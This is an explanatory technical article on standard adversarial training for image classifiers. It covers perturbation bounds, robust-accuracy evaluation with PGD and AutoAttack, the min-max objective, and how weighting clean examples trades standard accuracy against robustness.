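# Standard Adversarial Training with a Fixed Perturbation Bound

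## Adversarial examples, perturbation bounds and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, withstand small malicious changes to its input. During training, an algorithm alters each example within a size limit to increase the model's error, and the model learns from the altered version, often alongside the original. The standard method uses the same limit for every example. The resulting models resist far more attacks than ordinarily trained models, but make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

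A classifier of this kind is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes the pixel values of an image and computes a score, or logit, for each class, then predicts the class with the highest score. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the probability of the predicted class is called the confidence. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a labelled example. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. It is close to zero for a confident right answer and very large for a confident wrong one. Gradient descent calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, moves them all slightly in those directions, and repeats this many thousands of times.

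### Small changes that alter the answer

An attack uses the same method as training, but the attacker holds the parameters fixed and changes the input in the direction that raises the loss (Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson, 2018, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*). The result is an adversarial example, an input changed within some bound to raise the model's loss, usually until the model gives a wrong answer.

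The best-known example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took GoogLeNet, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, and a picture that it labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. For every pixel value, they computed whether a slight increase or decrease would raise the loss, then moved the value in that direction by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The new picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

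Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its n inputs, to explain how such small perturbations can have such a large effect. If the weights have average absolute value m and the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε × m × n, because every change raises it. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has about 150,000 inputs, so the total can be large even when ε is tiny. Random noise of the same size changes the score much less, since its effects mostly cancel. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave in a nearly linear way over short distances, and the ease with which their one-step attack worked supports that view.

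### The size of a change

To say that a change is small one has to measure it. Let δ be the list of differences between the altered image and the original, one for each pixel value. Two measures are common:

- The maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single value.
- The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images.

The perturbation bound ε is the largest norm that the attacker's perturbation may have. Under the maximum norm, each pixel value can change by up to ε independently of the others, so the permitted images fill a box around the original. Under the Euclidean norm, they fill a ball of radius ε.

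An ordinary digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so one step becomes 1/255. A bound of 8/255 in the maximum norm therefore lets every value change by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 100 can change to anything from 92 to 108.

The two norms allow different perturbations. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values. (CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images, in a hundred classes.) Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves an image a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, well outside the Euclidean bound of 0.5 that is usual for this dataset. An attacker can stay within that Euclidean bound while changing a single value by half its range, which exceeds the per-value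 limit of 8/255. Neither region contains the other, so a robustness figure for one does not carry over to the other.

In both cases the bound stands in for something harder to define, the changes that a person would ignore. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) chose the permitted set to capture perceptual similarity and left better notions of similarity to future work. Using such a bound assumes that a change below ε leaves the image's true class unchanged, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) spelled out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Whether this holds depends on ε and on the images. A bound of 0.3, ten times the usual figure for CIFAR-10, is workable for MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, because its pixels are nearly all black or white and a person can still read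 the digit. Above 0.5 the assumption fails for any dataset, because, as Mądry and colleagues pointed out, an attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey.

The norm bound also excludes some changes that wouldn't bother a person. Slightly rotating a photograph, for example, can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255. Carlini and colleagues conceded that norm bounds match real threats poorly, but defended them on the grounds that a model that fails within such a small bound will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker too. That seems right, but robustness within the bound doesn't prove that a model is safe outside it.

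### Standard and robust accuracy

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines ideal robust accuracy as the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Leaving the image unaltered counts as a permitted change, so robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy.

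True robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within a given bound. Nobody can compute it for a network of useful size, and the problem is NP-hard (intractable in the worst case) even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after a particular attack within a particular bound. A successful attack proves that the model fails on that image, but a better attack might succeed where this one failed, so the reported number is an upper limit on the true one. It has no definite meaning unless the bound and the attack are also reported.

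A classifier's measured robustness depends on the perturbation bound. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested one CIFAR-10 classifier at two perturbation bounds. Its standard accuracy was about 91%, but its robust accuracy was 48% at 4/255 and 10% at 8/255.

Measured robustness also depends on the choice of attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack that caused the panda to be labeled a gibbon, with a bound of 8/255. They then used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps that raise the loss and, after each step, brings the image back within the bound if it has moved outside. With the same network and bound, seven steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 50.0%, and twenty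 steps reduced it to 45.8%.

Those differences are modest because the network was partly robust. With other defences, a weak attack can make a model look robust when it isn't. Gradient attacks need a nonzero gradient, and a model can lack one without being any safer. For example, multiplying all of a classifier's logits by a thousand leaves its decisions unchanged, but the probability of the winning class rounds to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking. Croce and Hein tested a network with 93.52% standard accuracy that kept 89.48% under an attack on the cross-entropy loss, which would have made it by far the most robust classifier at the time. A second attack with the same bound but a different loss reduced its accuracy to 0.00%.

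Carlini and colleagues concluded from many such cases that an evaluation should assume an attacker who knows everything about the defence. It should also include attacks designed against that defence, because the default settings of existing attacks suit older models. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a way to test the evaluation itself. Researchers build a near-copy of the defended model, plant a known adversarial example in it, and run the original evaluation on the copy. If the attack misses the planted example, its failure against the original model is not evidence of robustness.

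### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill and time, and two research groups rarely do it in the same way. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, and it has become the common test. It runs them in order, each on the images that have survived the ones before:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. This is PGD with an automatic step size: it starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when the loss stops rising fast enough, and resumes from the best point found so far.
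2. Auto-PGD on a loss that compares logits, aimed in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, where the other attacks look for the highest loss within the bound.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 for each image, and keeps those that help.

The second attack is designed to avoid the masking just described. In its basic form, its loss is −(z_y − z_o) / (z₁ − z₃), where z_y is the logit of the correct class, z_o is the highest logit among the other classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. Multiplying every logit by a thousand scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss stays the same and its slope does not vanish. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

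Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. For all but one, the robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the exception, it was 0.03 points higher. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell by a comparatively small 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

Running plain PGD for more steps does not eliminate the difference between its results and AutoAttack's. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tests recent ImageNet classifiers at 4/255 with both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. Accuracy is lower under AutoAttack each time, usually by two to four points. The ranking of two models can also change. One model led another by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but trailed it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack, although the second difference is only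 seven of the 1,000 test images.

RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on this test. Its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves on submitted models, using bounds that are now standard in the field. In the maximum norm, these are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. A separate CIFAR-10 list uses a bound of 0.5 in the Euclidean norm. The maintainers exclude kinds of models that a fixed set of attacks can't evaluate reliably, such as those with random components or zero gradients. If another attack yields a lower accuracy for a listed model, they report that figure too.

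The last provision is needed because AutoAttack also gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues describe a network whose designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack measured 18.50%. Much of the drop came from Square Attack, which was suspicious because an attack that doesn't use gradients should not beat attacks that do. When the researchers reran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, the figure fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now issues a warning when Square Attack beats the gradient-based attacks. Running a reduced version of AutoAttack also affects the scores, though less. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used three of the four attacks, 40 steps instead of 100, and a quarter of the test images, and reports scores about half a point above the leaderboard's. A difference of that size between two papers may come from how the attack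 was run rather than from the models.

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has almost no robustness at a perturbation bound of 8/255. RobustBench lists one with 94.78% standard accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the leaderboard held 186 robust models in its four lists by July 2026, and the most robust of those for CIFAR-10 classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack. That is a large gain in robustness, but the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on unaltered images. Why does training for robustness lower standard accuracy when the permitted changes are supposed to leave the correct label unchanged? And how much of the loss comes from using the same fixed ε for every image, whether clear or ambiguous?

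## The training objective and how it is run

The general objective of adversarial training is a weighted sum of two losses, one on the original images and one on the worst versions of them that the perturbation bound permits. Training searches for the parameters θ that minimise the average, over all labelled examples (x, y), of

α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · max L(θ, x + δ, y),

where the maximum runs over every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The first term is the clean loss and the second is the adversarial loss. The clean weight α lies between 0 and 1 and sets their shares. With α = 1 this is ordinary training. With α = 0 only the adversarial loss remains, and researchers call the result the min-max objective, since it minimises a maximum. Every example gets the same ε.

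Papers differ in what they call standard adversarial training. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for the case α = 0, as do many other papers. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives a looser definition, training a model by including adversarial examples in the training set, which covers any α below 1.

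Even with α = 0, pushing the adversarial loss towards zero also pushes the clean loss towards zero, because leaving an image unaltered is one of the permitted perturbations and the adversarial loss is therefore never smaller than the clean loss. If the cross-entropy on an image stayed below ln 2 (about 0.693) for every permitted perturbation, the correct class would always have a probability above one half, so no attack within the bound could change the prediction. However, nobody can compute the maximum cross-entropy over those perturbations for a deep network.

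### A case with an exact answer

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, a short formula gives the maximum. The model computes a score w·x + b and predicts the class +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its loss on an example with label y is ln(1 + e^(−y(w·x + b))). As with any weighted sum, moving every input by ε in its most harmful direction shifts the score towards the wrong class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which mathematicians write ‖w‖₁. With a constant b added, the formula that Feng and Paudice (2026) give in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* for the adversarial loss is

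ln(1 + e^(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁)).

A linear model with w = (2, −1) and b = 0 gives the point x = (0.5, 0.2), which has label +1, a score of 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. Since ‖w‖₁ = 3, the attacker can lower the score by 3ε by reducing the first input by ε and raising the second by ε.

| ε | Worst input | Score | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.371 | +1 |
| 0.1 | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.474 | +1 |
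| 0.3 | (0.2, 0.5) | −0.1 | 0.744 | −1 (wrong) |

With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.5, this example would contribute 0.423 to the training objective, the average of 0.371 and 0.474. At ε = 0.3, the model misclassifies the point after perturbation, because the decision boundary is 0.8 / 3 = 0.267 away from the original point in the maximum norm.

Training can make the point safe by changing the weights. With w = (2, 0), the score is 1.0 and falls only to 0.4 in the worst case at ε = 0.3. The second input has a value of 0.2, and an attacker with a bound of 0.3 can reverse its sign, so the best weight on it for this example is zero. A zero weight also removes any help the second input might have given in classifying other points.

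Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rose from 1.6% to 99% under the exact worst-case perturbation with ε = 0.25. They also compared the term ε‖w‖₁ with weight decay, a common technique that adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. The adversarial term sits inside the loss, so its effect fades once the model classifies an example by a wide margin, whereas the weight-decay penalty remains. They warned that this fading might not happen, and that adversarial training worsens the fit of a model that already struggles to fit its data.

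### One training step

A deep network has no such formula, so PGD searches for a bad perturbation and training uses the one it finds. A step of training with the maximum norm goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images from the training set.
2. Add to each pixel value a random number between −ε and ε. This is the random start.
3. Holding the parameters fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Move every pixel value by a small amount s in the direction that raises the loss.
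4. Project the image back into the permitted region: any value more than ε from the original returns to the nearest permitted value, and any value outside the valid pixel range returns to the end of that range.
5. Repeat the last two operations a fixed number of times.
6. Compute the loss on the final altered images and, unless α = 0, on the originals. Weight the two by 1 − α and α.
7. Holding the altered images fixed, compute the gradient of this total with respect to the parameters, and update them.

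Each attack step replaces x′ with Π(x′ + s · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y))), where ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the image and Π is the projection. In the earlier example, the red value of 100 can range from 92 to 108 under a bound of 8/255. If the random start puts it at 97 and the gradient stays positive, steps of 2 take it to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The sixth step would reach 109, so the projection returns it to 108, and the seventh leaves it there.

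Using only the sign of the gradient gives every pixel value a full step, however small its gradient. This suits the maximum norm, which depends only on the largest change to any one value, so changing many values by the same amount doesn't increase it. Projection is also simple for this norm. Liang and colleagues prove in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) that applying the limits on the change and on the pixel range in either order gives the nearest permitted image. With the Euclidean norm, either order gives a permitted image, but generally not the nearest one.

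For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a bound of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. For MNIST, they used a bound of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. In both cases the steps add up to more than the bound, so an image that starts near the original can still reach the edge of the box. They saw no gain in running PGD from several random starts per batch, since each image gets a new start every time it comes up in training. The settings have changed little since then. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, uses ten-step PGD with a fixed bound of 8/255.

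The attack takes most of the computation. An ordinary update takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient, and each PGD step takes another forward and backward pass. An update with a seven-step attack therefore takes about eight times as much computation as an ordinary update, and one with the 40-step MNIST attack takes about 41 times as much. Including the loss on clean examples adds another forward and backward pass.

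*Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses models trained with free adversarial training, a 2019 method that reduces computation by using one backward pass to get the gradients for both the image and the parameters. It uses each batch several times in a row, updating the perturbation and the parameters together each time and carrying the perturbation over to the next repetition. A simpler way to reduce computation is to attack with a single step, as in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), which adds one-step adversarial examples to the training data. This takes only about twice as much computation as ordinary training, but early experiments on ImageNet exposed a serious weakness in the approach.

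### Why a fixed perturbation gives a useful gradient

The last operation in the training step treats the altered images as ordinary data, even though they depend on the parameters and a different perturbation may be the worst one once the model changes. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that with their sign-based attack, gradient descent cannot account for how the perturbation will change with the parameters. They also tried attacks that let the gradient account for this change, such as adding a scaled gradient instead of its sign, but these reduced test error less.

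A theorem that J. M. Danskin published in 1967, in a book on weapons allocation, explains why it can be harmless to ignore how the worst-case perturbation changes with the model's parameters θ. Let φ(θ) be the largest loss over all permitted perturbations. If only one perturbation δ* attains that loss at the current θ, and the loss varies smoothly with θ, then the gradient of φ there equals the gradient of the loss with δ held at δ*. This is because φ(θ) is never below the loss at δ*, which is one of the permitted perturbations, and the two are equal at the current θ. Their graphs therefore touch there without crossing, and smooth curves that touch in this way have the same slope at that point.

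The logistic-regression example satisfies these conditions. A small change in w does not change the sign of either weight, so at ε = 0.1 the worst input stays at (0.4, 0.3). A gradient step at that input, with a learning rate of 1 and α = 0, moves the weights from (2, −1) to about (2.15, −0.89) and lowers the adversarial loss from 0.474 to 0.439.

Deep networks break the conditions in several ways, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledged two of them. First, common components such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have a kink where no gradient exists. Mądry and colleagues considered this unimportant because a network almost never lands exactly on a kink. Second, PGD finds only a local maximum of the loss. They argued that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region around it, so the update still improves the network against an attacker confined to that region.

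Training can stall when the attack falls far short of the maximum loss. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang and colleagues give the example of a network with one parameter θ and the loss max(θx′, 0)², where the attacker can choose any x′ from −1 to 1. At θ = 1, the worst choice is x′ = 1, which gives a loss of 1 and a gradient that would lead training to reduce θ. But the loss is flat at x′ = 0. If the attack stops there, the loss and the gradient for θ are both 0, so training stalls with the model still vulnerable. The strength of the attack therefore matters during training as well as in evaluation. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), Maini, Wong and Kolter state that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to adversarial training, because PGD does not solve the inner problem exactly. They justify the method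 by its results.

Even if the attack always finds a worst-case perturbation, a training step can raise the adversarial loss. Mądry and colleagues concluded from the theorem that stepping against the gradient at any worst-case perturbation lowers this loss, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step raises it at any learning rate. This can happen when several perturbations tie for the worst. Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, both currently 0, and two perturbations produce losses of 1 + 2u + v and 1 − 2u + v. Both losses are 1, so an attack may return either perturbation. If it returns the first, a step of size r against its gradient changes u by −2r and v by −r. The first loss falls to 1 − 5r, but the second rises to 1 + 3r, so the adversarial loss increases. Lowering v alone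 would have reduced both losses.

So the right direction depends on all the tied perturbations. Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that collects several adversarial examples for each image and, according to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), searches for the best combination of their gradients. On CIFAR-10, this method gained robustness faster than PGD training in the early stages and was more stable. But PGD training did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network. Latorre and colleagues wrote that current theory could not explain this.

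Optimisation can be difficult even in logistic regression, where the worst-case perturbation can be computed exactly. Wu and colleagues proved in 2024 that with ordinary training on data that a linear model can separate, the loss may rise and fall at first but eventually decreases at every step. Feng and Paudice proved that with adversarial training, the loss may keep rising from time to time forever. Their construction is a single example with one large input and a huge number of inputs smaller than ε. The weights on the small inputs should be zero, but gradient descent keeps overshooting, and each nonzero weight adds to ε‖w‖₁. They also proved that the adversarial loss still tends to zero on any fixed dataset that a linear model can separate robustly, though no rate holds for all datasets.

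Theory gives a reason to expect the usual update to work but doesn't guarantee that it will. The practical evidence is better. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss on the adversarial training examples fell steadily.

### From mixed data to the min-max objective

The mixed objective came before the min-max one. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples and also tried training on them. They used L-BFGS, a computationally intensive general-purpose optimiser, to search for the smallest change that would make the network assign an image to a chosen wrong class, with no fixed bound on the size of the change. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed it into the MNIST training set. A small network with two hidden layers reached a test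 error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for similar networks with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. These errors were measured on ordinary images because they hoped that training on adversarial examples would improve ordinary accuracy. The gain appeared only when they perturbed the outputs of the network's layers and used those to train the layers above.

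Goodfellow and colleagues made the method fast enough for regular use. Their fast gradient sign method, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), is the one-step attack that caused the panda to be classified as a gibbon. It needs only one gradient, so they could attack the current model at every training update. They gave the clean and adversarial losses equal weight, α = 0.5, which was their first guess and was not tuned. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the error on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Two networks that they trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size still had errors of 86.2% and 90.4% under the attack.

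Adversarial training also reduced the error on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and an enlarged network averaged 0.78%. The adversarially trained network was still far from fully robust. When it misclassified an altered digit, its average confidence was 81.4%. The 17.9% error rate was measured with the same one-step attack used in training, so it is little evidence of how the network would perform against stronger attacks.

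In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied one-step adversarial training to ImageNet with Inception v3, a large network. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial versions, made by taking one step towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Each adversarial image had a weight of 0.3 in the loss and each clean image a weight of 1, so the clean weight α was about 0.77. Unlike in the usual mixed objective, no image appeared in both versions in the same batch. They also chose the bound ε at random for each image, up to 16/255, because networks trained with a fixed ε had become robust only to that value.

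Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy against that attack, but nearly all of the improvement disappeared against attacks with several small steps. At 8/255, accuracy against the original attack rose from 27.2% with ordinary training to 74.5%, while standard accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 77.6%. When the attack moved repeatedly towards the least likely class, accuracy at 8/255 was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network. Under a multi-step attack that raised the loss on the correct class, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 23.5%, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 26.4%.

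Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained on the fast gradient sign method could classify attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones. One such network classified 76.6% of unaltered images correctly but 88.7% of images under the attack at 8/255. The attack uses the correct label to choose its direction, and because a single step is so simple and predictable, the network had apparently learned to infer the label from the perturbation. They called this label leaking. It disappeared when they used multi-step attacks or attacks that did not use the correct label. They also found a small amount in the MNIST network from 2014, which leaked 79 labels out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3.

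Kurakin and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, training on multi-step attacks, but saw no benefit and suggested that much larger models might be necessary. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, other researchers soon established that the apparent robustness of one-step training came from gradient masking.

### Training on PGD alone

A year later, Mądry and colleagues succeeded with multi-step training on smaller datasets. They set α to 0, so that the network trained only on adversarial images. They made those images with PGD.

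Madry et al. first checked whether PGD solves the inner problem well enough. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much worse perturbations, and that a network robust to PGD would resist all such attacks. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network, whose robust accuracy fell by only 3 points when Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on it years later. The experiment cannot rule out rare, worse perturbations that gradient-based attacks fail to find.

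The CIFAR-10 experiments compared three kinds of training on two networks, one with layers ten times as wide as the other. All the attacks used a bound of 8/255.

| Network | Training images | Standard accuracy | One-step attack | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Unaltered | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | One-step | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
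| Wide | One-step | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

One-step training failed as it had on ImageNet, but more severely. Both networks classified images from a one-step attack more accurately than ordinary images, but got every image wrong under a 20-step attack. PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under the 20-step attack to 45.8%, compared with 3.5% after ordinary training, but lowered its standard accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%.

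It is hard to tell why multi-step training worked here and not on ImageNet, because the two studies differed in their data, networks, weight on clean images and ε. Mądry and colleagues emphasize capacity, meaning the size of the network and so the complexity of the functions it can represent. A simple boundary may separate two sets of points but still cut through the boxes of permitted images around them. The boundary often has to bend much more to keep every box on the correct side.

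They tested this on MNIST by starting with a tiny network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubling its size. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image. The smallest networks could learn to classify ordinary digits accurately, but when trained on PGD examples, they predicted the same digit for every image. Larger networks reached a lower adversarial loss in training. Kurakin and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with one-step training on ImageNet, where robustness to one-step attacks kept increasing as they added filters, up to twice the normal number.

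MNIST was much easier than CIFAR-10 for networks with enough capacity. A PGD-trained network with convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, compared with 99.2% for the same network after ordinary training. At ε = 0.3, the PGD-trained network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack Mądry and colleagues ran on it, which used 100 steps and 20 random starts. A single-step attack reduced the ordinarily trained network's accuracy to 6.4%.

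The network was small enough for the researchers to see how it did this. It used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of those had a single nonzero weight. These filters and the ReLU that followed set every pixel value below some threshold to zero, so perturbations to dark pixels had no effect unless they crossed the threshold. This works because MNIST images are almost purely black and white. When the researchers built the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD made it misclassify every test image.

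CIFAR-10 photographs allow no such shortcut, and on them the wider network did better in both standard accuracy and robustness. PGD training lowered standard accuracy by 13.3 points in the narrow network and 7.9 points in the wide one, which was also about 2 points more robust.

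## What the clean-loss term does

Training only on PGD examples lowered the standard accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks by 8 to 13 points. Researchers have tried several ways of giving clean images some weight again. This usually recovers part of the lost accuracy but reduces robustness.

### Half-clean batches

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) tested whether standard accuracy dropped only because networks were trained solely on adversarial examples. They trained networks on batches of half natural and half adversarial images, which corresponds to α = 0.5, and compared them with networks trained on only natural or only adversarial images.

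| Data and bound | Standard accuracy, clean only | Standard, half and half | Standard, adversarial only | Robust accuracy, half and half | Robust, adversarial only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 92.20% | 90.13% | 89.64% | 69.10% | 69.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 92.20% | 88.27% | 86.54% | 55.60% | 57.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.20% | 84.72% | 79.57% | 37.56% | 41.93% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.31% | 99.17% | 97.37% | 89.51% | 89.92% |

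The networks trained only on clean images had robust accuracy below 1% at all four of these bounds.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training only on adversarial images lowered standard accuracy by 12.6 points. Mixing in clean images recovered 5.2 of those points but lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points. At 2/255, mixing recovered only 0.5 of the 2.6 points lost. Tsipras and colleagues concluded that mixing slightly improves standard accuracy but usually lowers robust accuracy by a roughly proportional amount. That fits their theorem that on some data no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. MNIST is an exception, since mixing recovered nearly all of the lost standard accuracy there and lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

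The test covers only one value of α and, on CIFAR-10, only one small network. Still, more than half of the CIFAR-10 drop remained at every bound in the table, so the absence of clean images can't be the main cause.

### Moving along the trade-off curve

Changing α tends to raise one kind of accuracy and lower the other. To see why, suppose training can reach only three models, A, B and C, and produces the one with the lowest weighted total.

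| Model | Clean loss | Adversarial loss | Total at α = 0 | Total at α = 0.5 | Total at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.10 | **0.38** |
| B | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.20 | **0.85** | 0.57 |
| C | 0.9 | 1.0 | **1.00** | 0.95 | 0.91 |

As α rises, the choice moves from C to B to A, with the clean loss falling and the adversarial loss rising at each step. If training could also reach a model with a clean loss of 0.2 and an adversarial loss of 0.9, that model would be chosen in all three columns and α would hardly matter. So α affects which of the reachable models is chosen, but changing it doesn't make a better model reachable. Real training follows this pattern only roughly, because it doesn't find the exact minimum and because a lower loss doesn't always mean higher accuracy on test images.

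Tracing the curve this way normally takes a separate training run for every α. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, avoided this by making α an input to the network. For each training image, they drew α at random from 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, gave it to the network with the image, and used it to weight the two losses. Small extra networks converted α into a scale and a shift for the values inside each layer. After training, the user can change the network's behaviour by setting α.

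On SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, one such network could move from 94.43% standard and 62.16% robust accuracy to 97.07% and 37.32%, a gain of 2.6 points on ordinary images and a loss of almost 25 under attack. Its trade-off curve was close to that of networks trained separately for each α, and in places slightly above it, even at values of α not used in its training. Wang and colleagues measured robustness with PGD and similar gradient attacks at 8/255 rather than with AutoAttack, so the robust figures are probably somewhat too high.

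Their first version did not work. Robust accuracy stayed between 61.81% and 62.62%, and standard accuracy below 94%, whether the user set α to 0 or 0.9. They traced the fault to batch normalisation.

### Why clean and adversarial images mix badly

A batch-normalisation layer takes the values that one filter produces across a batch of images, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then applies a learned scale and shift. At test time the layer uses running averages of the means and variances from training.

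Batch normalisation works well when all the images in a batch are of a similar kind. Suppose instead that half are clean and half adversarial, and that a filter's values average 0 on the clean images and 2 on the adversarial ones, with a variance of 1 in both cases. The whole batch then has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. Either kind normalised alone would centre on 0, but in the mixed batch the clean values centre on −0.71 and the adversarial ones on 0.71, so the later layers have to handle both.

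When Wang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at different values of α, the statistics of the last normalisation layer at α = 1 differed greatly from those at every other value, including α = 0.9. They therefore gave α = 1 its own normalisation layers and had all other values share a second set.

Mixing clean and adversarial images in training can severely reduce robustness. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained a 152-layer network on ImageNet with a bound of 16/255. Their attack pushed each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier to resist than an attack that can succeed with any wrong class, so their figures are not comparable with those for CIFAR-10. Under 2,000 attack steps, the network had 20.9% accuracy when trained with α = 0.5 and 39.2% when trained without clean images. Accuracy was 38.3% when they restored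 the clean images but used separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images.

Mixed training with shared layers also depended heavily on the strength of the training attack. Reducing the attack from 30 steps to 10 cut robust accuracy from 20.9% to 3.2%, while the network trained only on adversarial images lost 2.4 points. This may be why Kurakin and colleagues saw no benefit from multi-step training on ImageNet, since they also mixed clean and adversarial images in each batch, at bounds of up to 16/255.

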